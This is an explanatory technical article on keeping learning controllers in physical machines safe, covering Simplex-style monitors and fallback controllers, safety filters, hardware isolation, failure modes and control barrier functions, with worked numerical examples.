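# Safety constraints and sandboxes for controllers that learn while they run

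## What it means for a controller to learn while it runs

A controller is the part of a machine that reads measurements and computes, many times a second, what the motors, valves or pumps do next. Many controllers follow rules that engineers fixed before the machine started. Others keep changing their rules as the machine runs, using the data it produces. This helps when what they control changes, such as when an aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, a pump wears, or a patient's response to insulin shifts over the day. It also creates a safety problem, because the rules running the machine are no longer exactly the ones that engineers tested.

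Engineers confine a learning controller by putting a simpler, trusted layer between it and the machine and by limiting how far and how fast it can change itself. The arrangement is a sandbox if the controller can reach the machine only through that layer.

The physical system under control is the plant. Its state is the list of quantities that matter for predicting what it will do next, such as position, speed and temperature. At each tick of a clock the controller reads the state $s_t$, computes an action $a_t$, and typically holds that action until the next tick. The time between ticks is the sampling period. The plant meanwhile moves to a new state,

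$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t,$$

where $f$ describes the plant's dynamics and $\eta_t$ stands for disturbances such as gusts. The new state goes back to the controller, which closes the feedback loop. The rule that turns a state into an action is the policy. An online learner is a controller whose policy has parameters that keep changing during this loop. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, separate this from offline learning, in which engineers record data during a trial and update the model in a batch between trials.

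### Learning from tracking error and learning from reward

Adaptive control is the older kind of online learning. It dates from the 1960s and early work on high-performance aircraft and industrial plants. In the version that Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, the designer first writes down a reference model, a small simulation of how the plant ought to respond to commands. The difference between the plant's actual state and the reference model's state is the tracking error $e_k$. At every sampling instant an update law uses that error to shift the controller's gains, the numbers by which it multiplies its measurements and commands. For a plant with a single input the law is

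$$\Theta_{k+1} = \Theta_k - \Gamma\, \omega_k B^{\top} P e_k .$$

Here $\Theta$ contains the gains, $\omega_k$ contains the signals they multiply, and $B$ is the known direction in which an action pushes the plant. The matrix $P$ comes from the stability proof, and $\Gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. In effect, the law moves each gain in the direction that would have reduced the current error.

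Vernade and colleagues test an adaptive controller on a simulated joint with a sampling period of 0.01. Partway through, the joint's damping ratio falls from 10 to 0.1, which turns a stiff, sluggish joint into a loose one. The controller's gains change rapidly, and the joint keeps following its commands. It can do so even if the gains don't settle at their true values. Brunke and colleagues add that adaptive controllers tend to overfit to the latest observations. A rigorous proof for a controller that acts at discrete time steps typically needs small adaptation gains or a rule that keeps the parameters within bounds.

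A reinforcement learner needs no reference model. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its policy to increase the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Most of the designs that matter for physical control are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate $q(s,a)$ of how much future reward will follow if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the learning step moves $q(s,a)$ towards

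$$r + \gamma\, q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is an action that the current policy produces in the new state. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. An error in the critic therefore becomes an error in the policy some steps later.

The learner stores its transitions in a replay buffer, a sliding window of past experience from which it draws random samples for each update. In the worked example of Vernade and colleagues, the buffer holds 100,000 transitions and each update uses 256 of them. Learning from the buffer is off-policy, which means the data may come from older versions of the policy or from a different controller, whereas on-policy methods use only data that the current policy has just generated. The difference matters once another controller can take over the plant. In the *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which pairs a neural controller with a simpler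 baseline controller, retraining happens while the baseline drives the plant and can use samples of what the neural controller would have done.

To find out whether a different action would earn more, the learner has to try one. In continuous control, it usually does this by adding random perturbations, called exploration noise, to its actions. Adaptive control has a similar difficulty, since there is little to learn about a plant's dynamics while it holds steady at its target. Many adaptive controllers still track well without deliberate excitation because they learn only what the tracking task requires. The problem is harder in reinforcement learning, where early actions are often random and a random action on a real machine can do damage.

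The obvious alternative to learning while running is to train the policy in simulation and deploy it frozen. Vernade and colleagues trained a policy for a million steps on a simulated running robot with six joints, then deployed it without further learning. After 200,000 steps of deployment, they halved the damping in every joint, as lubrication might, and the frozen policy's performance fell sharply. They then tried having a frozen policy choose joint angles while an adaptive controller underneath converted the angles into torques. This arrangement recovered from the change. They let the adaptive layer alter only one kind of gain, because a change in damping alone requires no other adjustment. To keep the layer stable, though, they used a step size of $10^{-7}$ and imposed a hard clamp. They also replaced the tracking error with a one-step prediction error, which gives up the guarantees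 of the linear theory.

There is a real case for learning in operation, but it comes from a simulation in which a fall does no damage. Vernade and colleagues point out that the standard reinforcement-learning objective rewards the policy that training eventually reaches, and that the learner can violate safety constraints before then, even if the designer writes them into the rewards. A controller that never stops learning carries this risk for as long as it runs.

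### Failure, safety and room to brake

Engineers begin specifying what a learner must not do by defining the failure set, the states that the plant must never enter. For a vehicle approaching a wall, these are the states in which it has hit the wall. Being outside the failure set now is a weak requirement. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not failed yet but would need to decelerate at more than 160 times the acceleration of gravity to stop in time.

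The safe set consists of the states from which some permitted sequence of actions avoids failure for all time. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works out the braking case exactly. If the vehicle approaches at speed $v$ and can decelerate at no more than $\bar{u}$, it is in the safe set when its distance $p$ from the wall satisfies

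$$p \ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2\bar{u}} .$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 39 metres from a stationary obstacle, it is still undamaged but can no longer brake in time to avoid a collision.

The sampling period makes the requirement a little stricter. Suppose the car is 41 metres away, just inside the safe set, and the learner's action is to hold speed for the next tenth of a second. At the next tick the car is 39 metres away, outside the safe set. A check based only on the current state would pass this action, so a useful check must also cover the state the action leads to.

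The safe set assumes that the best possible braking is available. In practice a particular controller has to do the braking, and it may be a simple one. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the installed fallback controller can avoid failure. If the fallback in the example brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared, perhaps to protect passengers, it needs 80 metres. Between 40 and 80 metres the car is in the safe set but outside the recoverable region: a better controller could save it, and the one on board cannot. An arrangement that relies on this fallback has to intervene before the car comes within 80 metres at that speed. A weak fallback therefore takes away room in which the learner could have operated. (Usage varies. Hobbs and colleagues apply the term "safe set" to the region that a given controller can keep safe, and call the largest achievable one the viability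 kernel.)

For a car approaching a wall, the boundary is a parabola that one can derive by hand. With more state variables and irregular obstacles, finding it takes heavy computation. In both cases the boundary depends on the value assumed for $\bar{u}$. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 67 metres to stop, so a boundary drawn for dry asphalt is 27 metres too close to the wall.

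### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

Brunke and colleagues sort safety guarantees into three levels. A safety rule has the form $c(s,a) \le 0$, so a positive value of $c$ means a violation.

A hard guarantee states that $c(s_t,a_t) \le 0$ at every step. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this requires a conformant model of the plant, meaning one whose predictions cover everything the real plant might do that bears on safety. The model can be much cruder than the plant, provided that it errs on the side of including too much. Without such a model, no hard guarantee is available. A very crude conformant model still supports the guarantee but rules out many harmless actions.

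A probabilistic guarantee states that

$$\Pr\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le 0\big) \ge p$$

for some chosen $p$ below 1. It suits cases in which measurement errors and disturbances have no firm bounds. One should read the small print on the time scale, since in this form the probability applies to each step separately. With a sampling period of 0.01 seconds, a controller takes 100 steps a second. A per-step probability of 0.9999 sounds strict, yet it is compatible with an average of one violation every 100 seconds.

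A soft guarantee only encourages compliance. The simplest kind subtracts a penalty from the reward after each violation, and the learner trades that penalty against everything else it earns. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, and a faster driving style earns 2 extra points per trip but raises the chance of a crash by one in a thousand. The added risk subtracts an average of 1 point per trip, so the faster style still scores higher on average. A larger penalty would reverse that result, but the designer has to guess the right size in advance. Soft methods are attractive mainly because they need no model, since the learner picks up the safety rule from experience. Krasowski and colleagues note that this experience includes violations, especially early in training.

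In practice, designers mix the levels, often treating actuator limits as hard and state limits as soft. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with aircraft attitude or grid voltage, and soft ones for preferences or for excursions the plant can recover from, such as a slight overspeed. It advises combining soft penalties in training with a hard filter on the actions that reach the plant. That seems right for a policy that stops learning before deployment, but an online learner trains while it controls the plant, so it needs the hard filter from the start.

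### Why a budget for expected cost does not exclude disaster

Much of the safe reinforcement-learning literature uses a more refined soft guarantee. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical frame for reinforcement learning: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c_t$ for undesirable events, this time a running charge that the learner accumulates, and a budget $d$ for the total:

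$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

This improves on a plain penalty because the designer states an acceptable level of cost instead of guessing an exchange rate between cost and reward. However, the constraint limits only the expected cost. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, nothing else has a cost, and the limit is 0.01 per episode. The expected cost then equals the probability of a crash, so a policy with a 1 per cent chance of crashing in each episode just satisfies the constraint, even though it has a 63 per cent chance of crashing at least once in a hundred independent episodes. If each episode lasts an hour, the permitted crash rate is ten million times the $10^{-9}$ per hour that Hobbs and colleagues cite as commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure.

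Averaging also hides how violations are spread across episodes. Suppose a constraint allows a cooling controller to exceed a temperature limit for an average of 10 steps per episode. The controller can exceed it for 10 steps in every episode, or for 1,000 steps in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. Both policies have the same average and satisfy the constraint, but the equipment may survive the short overshoots and burn out in the long one.

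One could shrink the budget. But a learner that estimates expected cost from experience has to observe crashes in order to count them, and to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion episodes without a crash. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, change the requirement itself. They ask that

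$$\Pr\big[s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \ \text{for all } t\big] = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the failure set, and they describe this as the limiting case of a constrained process whose budget is exactly zero. Reward remains an average, and safety no longer does. To meet the condition from the first episode onwards, a designer needs to know in advance which actions keep the plant in the safe set, and that knowledge cannot come from the learner's own crashes.

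For wear, energy use or mild discomfort, the operator often cares about the average, and a budget is then a sensible tool, but it is unsuitable for events that must never happen.

### Constraining the actions or constraining the learner

A designer can apply constraints in two places. One is the channel between learner and plant, where a filter checks each action before it takes effect. The filter either replaces an action that would take the plant out of the region the fallback can handle, or corrects it with a formula such as a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the plant may approach the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues stress that such a filter does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the controller changes. This is nearly indispensable for an online learner, which changes at every update.

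The designer can also constrain the update itself by capping the size of each parameter change, keeping the parameters within fixed bounds, or testing a new version of the policy before it controls the plant. The running-robot experiment used a tiny step size and a clamped gain in this way to maintain stability. These constraints would still have been needed with a filter on actions, because a filter can keep a car from hitting the wall while the underlying policy gets worse with every update, until the fallback is driving most of the time.

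## Isolating the learner: monitor, fallback controller and switch

When a filter rejects the learner's actions, another controller has to drive the plant. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Crenshaw's (2008) dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on a running plant without having to trust them.

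The principle also works in ordinary software. A program can use a fast but unproven sorting routine if it checks that the output is correctly sorted and, when the check fails, discards the output and runs a slow, proven routine. A controller can't take back a bad action once the plant has moved, so the check has to come before the action.

### One control cycle

A Simplex system has a fallback controller, a monitor and a switch, all of which engineers verify in advance. (Much of the literature calls the learner the advanced controller, the fallback the baseline controller, and the monitor and switch together the decision module.) At each tick the learner reads the state $s_t$ and proposes an action $a^L_t$. The monitor uses a model of the plant to predict the next state and tests whether it lies in the recoverable region $\mathcal{R}$. If it does, the switch passes the proposal to the actuators.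 Otherwise the switch sends the fallback's action $\beta(s_t)$:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^L_t & \text{if } f(s_t, a^L_t) \in \mathcal{R}, \\ \beta(s_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The test that takes control away from the learner is the forward switching condition.

This works because the recoverable region contains no failure states and the fallback never leaves it: if $s \in \mathcal{R}$, then $f(s,\beta(s)) \in \mathcal{R}$. Suppose the plant starts inside the region. The next state is also inside, either because the monitor checked this before the switch passed the proposal or because the switch used the fallback. The same holds at every later tick, so the plant never reaches the failure set. This argument doesn't depend on the learner's parameters, so it still holds after any number of updates.

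Real plants have disturbances, so the monitor has to consider every state that the action could lead to, including the states between ticks. *Neural Simplex Architecture* gives three ways to implement the test. If the plant is deterministic, the monitor can simulate it for one step. If not, the monitor can compute the set of all states reachable within the step. The third method, which takes almost no computation during operation, is to shrink the recoverable region in advance by the furthest that any action could move the plant in one step, and to switch to the fallback controller whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. This method ignores the action that the learner proposed, so it rejects harmless actions near the boundary.

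*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) says that autonomous systems often adopt Simplex because the alternative, verifying the learned controller itself, is so hard. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues also choose Simplex as the run-time layer of their assurance scheme in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), and use testing to calibrate the monitor's thresholds.

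### Handing control back

In the original design, a controller that proposed even one unrecoverable action stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* adds a reverse switching condition, which determines when the learner may take control again, and retrains the learner while it is disabled.

The condition for returning control to the learner needs to be stricter than the monitor accepting the learner's current proposal. When the monitor would first accept a proposal again, the plant is probably still close to the boundary, and a learner that has just driven it there is likely to do so again. The two controllers could then alternate every few ticks. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that such alternation can itself make a system unstable.

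There is a safety reason too. On the tick when control returns, the switching rule in *Neural Simplex Architecture* consults only the reverse condition and doesn't apply the forward test to the learner's action. The reverse condition must therefore rule out every unrecoverable action that the learner could take, however unlikely:

$$\mathrm{RSC}(s) \ \Rightarrow\ f(s,a) \in \mathcal{R} \quad \text{for every action } a .$$

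One way to build the condition is to simulate the learner and the plant together for a number of steps and return control if no forward switch occurs. Another is to return control when the plant is more than a chosen distance from the nearest state in which the monitor would reject the learner's action. (The paper's formula for this distance has a supremum where the sense requires an infimum.)

Both methods depend on predicting what the learner will do, which is hard to do reliably while the learner is still changing. Exploration noise, or an update just after the handover, can produce an action outside the prediction. A designer can avoid this dependence by applying the forward test on every tick, including the one on which control returns to the learner. The reverse condition then only has to prevent needless switching back and forth, and a mistake in it reduces performance but does not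 compromise safety.

### A rover approaching an obstacle

*Neural Simplex Architecture* works out both thresholds for a small rover with 32 distance sensors around its edge. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second, it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, and it must stay at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. Another 0.01 metres allows for the part of an obstacle that could protrude undetected between neighbouring sensors. The time step is 0.1 seconds.

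Braking from top speed takes

$$\frac{0.8^2}{2 \times 1.6} = 0.2 \text{ metres,}$$

so a state at top speed is recoverable only if the smallest sensor reading is at least $0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41$ metres. At half that speed, 0.26 metres is enough.

The monitor applies this limit to the predicted state. At top speed the rover covers 0.08 metres in one tick. If it is driving straight at an obstacle and the learner proposes to hold speed, the switch acts once the current reading is below 0.49 metres. The fallback then starts braking between 0.41 and 0.49 metres from the obstacle and stops with at least 0.21 metres to spare.

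Control returns to the learner only when the smallest reading is at least

$$5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.41 = 0.81 \text{ metres.}$$

The factor of 5 is a design choice. It lets the learner drive at full speed towards the obstacle for five ticks, or half a second, before the monitor has to intervene again. This keeps the two controllers from alternating at every tick. The formula assumes top speed whatever the rover's actual speed, so it covers every action the learner could choose.

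The margins restrict where the rover can go. Both tests use the smallest of the 32 readings regardless of direction, so a wall beside the rover counts as much as one ahead. At top speed, the rover can't pass within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, and in a corridor narrower than about 1.8 metres the learner would never regain control.

In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the switch handed control to the fallback in only 456, but the fallback drove for an average of about 16 seconds in each of those (70,974 ticks in total). After braking to a stop, this fallback turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives until there is enough room to return control, which can take some time among obstacles.

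### Checking an escape plan at run time

The classical design requires engineers to prove in advance which states the fallback can handle. This is easy for a rover that simply brakes, but it can be very difficult for fast aircraft or a group of robots. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with a check on one specific escape plan at every tick.

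The learner proposes a single action. A second controller, which may also be unverified, extends it into a sequence by adding an escape manoeuvre and then a final action that the plant can repeat forever without harm, such as remaining stopped. The monitor predicts how the plant would behave over the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and the plant executes the learner's action. Otherwise, the plant executes the next action from the sequence that the monitor stored earlier.

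Suppose a car's stored plan is to hold its speed for one tick and then brake to a halt. After the first step, the learner proposes to accelerate, but the second controller can't find a way to stop in time afterwards. The monitor rejects the new sequence, and the car starts to brake as the stored plan prescribes.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof assumes an accurate model of the plant but nothing about the quality of either controller. A monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy these conditions, so a second theorem states when the learner keeps full control. The learner's proposals must all be recoverable, the second controller must find a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor must recognise it. Real components don't fully meet these requirements,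 so a real monitor will reject some good proposals.

In the multi-robot study, simulated robots started on a circle of radius 10 and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The researchers made the controllers unreliable by limiting the number of steps in each optimisation. With seven robots, the second controller once proposed escape paths that crossed. The monitor rejected them, and the robots followed the stored plan to safety. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times, but all the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart.

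The other study uses a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The escape plans come from neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was designed for encounters between two aircraft. When these networks alone directed three aircraft, two of the planes passed within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. In a test with fifteen aircraft, the networks alone led to a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

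Black-Box Simplex can also intervene less. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept them 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart, so they stayed much closer to their direct routes.

These results come from simulations in which the monitor had a good model of the plant. The aircraft simulation was deterministic, so a margin of half a foot is no evidence of safety under gusts or modelling errors. The multi-robot study did test uncertainty, and computing the possible future positions of seven robots took about 2 milliseconds of a 300-millisecond time step. But the aircraft controllers choose a new course every 2 seconds, and a laptop simulated each aircraft only 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could look only about 7 seconds ahead in that interval, and an escape manoeuvre may well take longer.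 Without faster or parallel code, the aircraft would follow stored plans much of the time, which is safe but gives up the benefit of having a better controller.

### Enlarging the recoverable region

One can also keep the classical design and extend what engineers have proved about the fallback. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this while the system runs. The method adapts the recoverable region and, if necessary, the fallback itself. It treats the advanced controller as a black box and leaves it unchanged.

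In their simplest example, a quantity $x$ must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial proof covers the fallback only for $x$ between −1 and 2. The advanced controller requests a move to 4. The monitor checks that the fallback would return $x$ from there to the proven region, then adds the new states, extending the region to 4. Later the advanced controller requests a move to 6. From there the existing fallback would let $x$ rise past 8, so a repair procedure searches for a patch, a short sequence of actions that leads back to proven states. Moving down twice is enough, and this patch extends the region to 6. Another patch extends it to 8. The plant never enters a new state before the proof for it is complete, so the guarantee holds throughout.

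Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The first lap required many proofs, but later laps needed only around 40 each. A routine check took about 10 milliseconds and a new proof less than a second. If a proof is not ready in time, the fallback can drive in the meantime and the monitor can use the result later. Repairing the fallback was far slower. Ten laps with repairs took 4 hours on one track and 18 on the other, so the researchers recommend doing the repairs in a simulator before deployment.

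The method tries to prove safety for a box of states around the one it needs, to avoid proving it one state at a time. Over 15,000 control cycles, quadrupling the box size reduced the number of successful extensions from 2,945 to 803. But the fallback took over 268 times instead of 123, because a larger box is more likely to contain a state for which the proof fails.

The racing controllers followed fixed rules, so their paths soon repeated and they needed fewer new proofs. An online learner keeps changing its path, and each change could require new proofs. The method would still be safe for such a learner, but the need for new proofs might fall much more slowly, or not at all during exploration.

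In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) give the learner more freedom by equipping a mobile robot with several fallback controllers and choosing among them according to the situation.

### Separating the learner from the machine

All these guarantees assume that the switch alone determines what reaches the actuators. But a learner that shares a computer with the monitor may crash the operating system, overwrite the monitor's memory or take so much processor time that the monitor runs late. Neural networks increase the risk because their software usually consists of large third-party libraries running on Linux, which is tuned for average speed rather than predictable timing.

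The simplest remedy is a separate computer, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest dedicated hardware for untrusted controllers. However, small robots and drones may not have the space or power for it. Nesti and colleagues use a single chip with a hypervisor, a small layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and divides it between virtual machines. One virtual machine runs the neural network, and the other contains the monitor, the fallback controller and the connections to the motors. They built this for a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright and for a small rover.

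On the pendulum, the network has three processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory. The trusted side has one core, 256 megabytes and a real-time operating system, which runs tasks to a strict schedule. The network cannot access the position sensors or the motor. The trusted side writes the measured state to a channel, the network reads it and computes an action, and the trusted side reads that action from another channel.

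Even with separate memory, the cores share the cache and the connection to main memory, so a network that moves a lot of data could slow down the monitor without touching the monitor's data. The hypervisor therefore gives each side a separate part of the cache and reserves memory bandwidth for it. It can also check a virtual machine for abnormal behaviour, shut it down and restore a trusted copy. For an online learner, that would mean going back to older parameters.

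The design also needs a watchdog, a timer that triggers a protective action when an expected signal fails to arrive. On the pendulum, the monitor is the watchdog and checks every 2 milliseconds that the network has delivered a fresh output. The control loop has a period of 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges with the network took 3.976 milliseconds, 24 microseconds short of the limit. Ten thousand cycles take 40 seconds, so a longer run would probably include a missed deadline. That need not topple the pendulum, because the trusted side can use the fallback without waiting for the network.

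The pendulum's monitor reduces the state to a single number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback takes over at 1 and returns control when the number falls below 0.1. Because the number grows with the square of the deviation, 0.1 corresponds to about a third of the distance to the edge. Unlike the forward condition described earlier, this test makes no prediction. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a bad action could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. They accepted the risk because computing time was limited, the estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments. Their choice is reasonable for a fixed network, but an online learner may produce actions unlike any in those experiments.

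The rover's trusted side limits the learner's authority in stages. The rover can travel at about 3 metres per second. As an obstacle gets closer, the trusted side caps the speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and finally stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop came within one sensor period of 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover weaved more and triggered the speed caps in the bends, but it finished the course without an emergency stop.

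The rover's safety case has a weakness, though. The researchers kept the zones at the rover's sides small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. But that limit is part of the network's output layer, on the untrusted side, and the simulated attack removed it. A fixed speed cap on the trusted side would have avoided relying on the network's own limit.

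The rover's trusted side also contains much more software than the pendulum's, which makes it harder to justify trusting it. It runs a reduced version of Linux and the robotics framework ROS 2, for which ready-made drivers were available, and the researchers report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Both networks had learned in simulation and did not change on the real machines. Nesti and colleagues list training on the physical system as a possible use of their design, but these experiments don't test it.

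### How the guarantee can fail

A sandbox can fail even if the monitor, switch and fallback all work as designed, because the sensor readings may be wrong. For example, the rover from *Neural Simplex Architecture* could be driving at top speed towards an obstacle with every distance reading 0.3 metres too long. The switch would hand over to the fallback when the reading was between 0.41 and 0.49 metres. The true gap would then be less than 0.19 metres, and the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle.

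A second sensor of the same type won't help if it has the same fault. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about digital systems is a software fault that affects every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor rather than duplicates. Nesti and colleagues' design has some of this diversity. Their monitor relies on LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers, and ignores the camera, so a misleading image can't affect it. But the monitor and the fallback have no second source of distances, so they miss any obstacle that the LiDAR misses.

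Delay can be as dangerous as a wrong measurement. The rover covers 0.08 metres per tick at top speed, so if the handover comes four ticks late, at most 0.17 metres remain and a collision is unavoidable. If the monitor has not finished in time, the switch must not pass the learner's proposal. In the classical design it can use the fallback, because the plant is still in the recoverable region. In Black-Box Simplex it can continue with the stored plan, which the monitor has already checked to the end. If the monitor might stall, the system needs a separate hardware timer that starts the fallback without it.

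The guarantee also fails if the learner has another route to the actuators. A diagnostic port or shared motor bus could give one to the learner, or to an intruder who has taken over its computer. On the rover of Nesti and colleagues, the hypervisor assigns each port to only one side. The trusted side has the motors, and the other has the camera and internet connection. The doubled speed commands in the simulated attack therefore still had to pass through the monitor.

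A learner can also cause unsafe actions indirectly. If its software could raise the value that the monitor uses for maximum braking, the monitor would overestimate the recoverable region and approve dangerous actions. Engineers therefore have to protect the plant model, the thresholds and the fallback's settings as carefully as the connection to the motors.

Finally, the fallback may be unsafe in the state where it takes over. The plant may have started outside the recoverable region, or the model may be wrong, as with the car on a wet road. Some fallbacks can also do very little to correct a mistake. The insulin delivery fallback in *Neural Simplex Architecture* can only switch off the pump. It cannot remove insulin already in the body, so the monitor has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

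A fallback may also depend on other parts of the system. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover with one controller for planning its mission and another for navigation, each with its own fallback. When the battery runs low, the planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last power station. This works only if the return journey uses no more energy than the outward one, which the navigation fallback guarantees but the advanced navigation controller does not. If only the planner switches to its fallback, the rover could run out of power on its way to recharge.

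Phan and colleagues therefore make both components switch together. They write a contract for each component that specifies what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return, and can then prove the safety of the whole rover from the contracts. Checking every combination of controllers would soon become impractical, since ten components with two controllers each have 1,024 combinations.

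## Turning a safety rule into a run-time check and a corrected action

When a Simplex monitor rejects a proposed action, the switch discards it completely. This is often more than safety requires, since opening a valve fully may be dangerous when opening it a little is not. To correct an unsafe proposal instead of discarding it, engineers need a check that identifies the safe actions in the current state and a rule that changes the proposal into one of them.

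Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$, which is 1 if verification shows that action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. It may reject a harmless action but must never accept a dangerous one. The accepted actions,

$$\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s) = \{a : \varphi(s,a) = 1\},$$

are therefore a subset of the truly safe ones, and a conservative check leaves out many of them.

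Engineers commonly build the check using barrier functions, reachability, predictive control or shields. The first three come from control theory, and all three recur in the ten years of conference sessions that Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) review in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. Shields come from computer science, where researchers developed similar methods to verify programs.

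### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula $h(s)$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. When the plant is on the boundary, $h$ must not decrease. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this rule alone is impractical for a filter, because it applies only on the boundary, a region without volume. The barrier condition extends it to the whole safe set:

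$$\dot h(s,a) \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(s), \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $a$. The plant may approach the boundary quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) gives the general definition, in which the right-hand side can use any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero. Engineers often use a constant multiple of $h$, as here.

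Take a tank whose level $x$ must not exceed 1, and let the action $u$ be the rate at which the level changes per second. With $h = 1 - x$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the condition becomes

$$u \ \le\ 0.5\,(1 - x).$$

At a level of 0.9, the largest permitted rate is 0.05, so the filter reduces a proposed rate of 0.20 to 0.05. At a level of 0.6, the same proposal would pass unchanged. If the learner keeps proposing 0.20, the gap between the level and 1 halves about every 1.4 seconds, so the level approaches 1 without reaching it.

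The designer chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter would leave the proposal of 0.20 unchanged until the level reached 0.9, then reduce the flow much more abruptly. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a gentler correction that starts further from the boundary.

When the plant has several actuators, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal $a^L$:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \ \lVert a - a^L \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s).$$

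*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) developed this approach with cars in mind and used the same optimisation to pursue the control objective. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, as in $\dot s = m(s) + b(s)\,a$, the barrier condition is a linear inequality in $a$, and the problem is a quadratic program that standard solvers can solve quickly. The correction changes smoothly as the plant nears the boundary, whereas a Simplex switch can jump to full braking, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers.

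The difficult part is finding $h$. For a car approaching a wall, the distance $p$ looks like the obvious choice, but it doesn't work. The learner controls acceleration, and the distance shrinks at the current speed $v$ whatever the acceleration is at that instant. The action doesn't appear in $\dot h$, so the condition can't constrain it. Using the braking formula instead gives $h = 2\bar{u}p - v^2$, where $\bar u$ is the maximum deceleration, and the condition becomes

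$$a \ \le\ -\bar u + \frac{\alpha\, h}{2v} .$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second with $\bar u = 5$ needs at least 40 metres to stop. The filter first requires braking at 60 metres if $\alpha = 1$ and at 45 metres if $\alpha = 4$.

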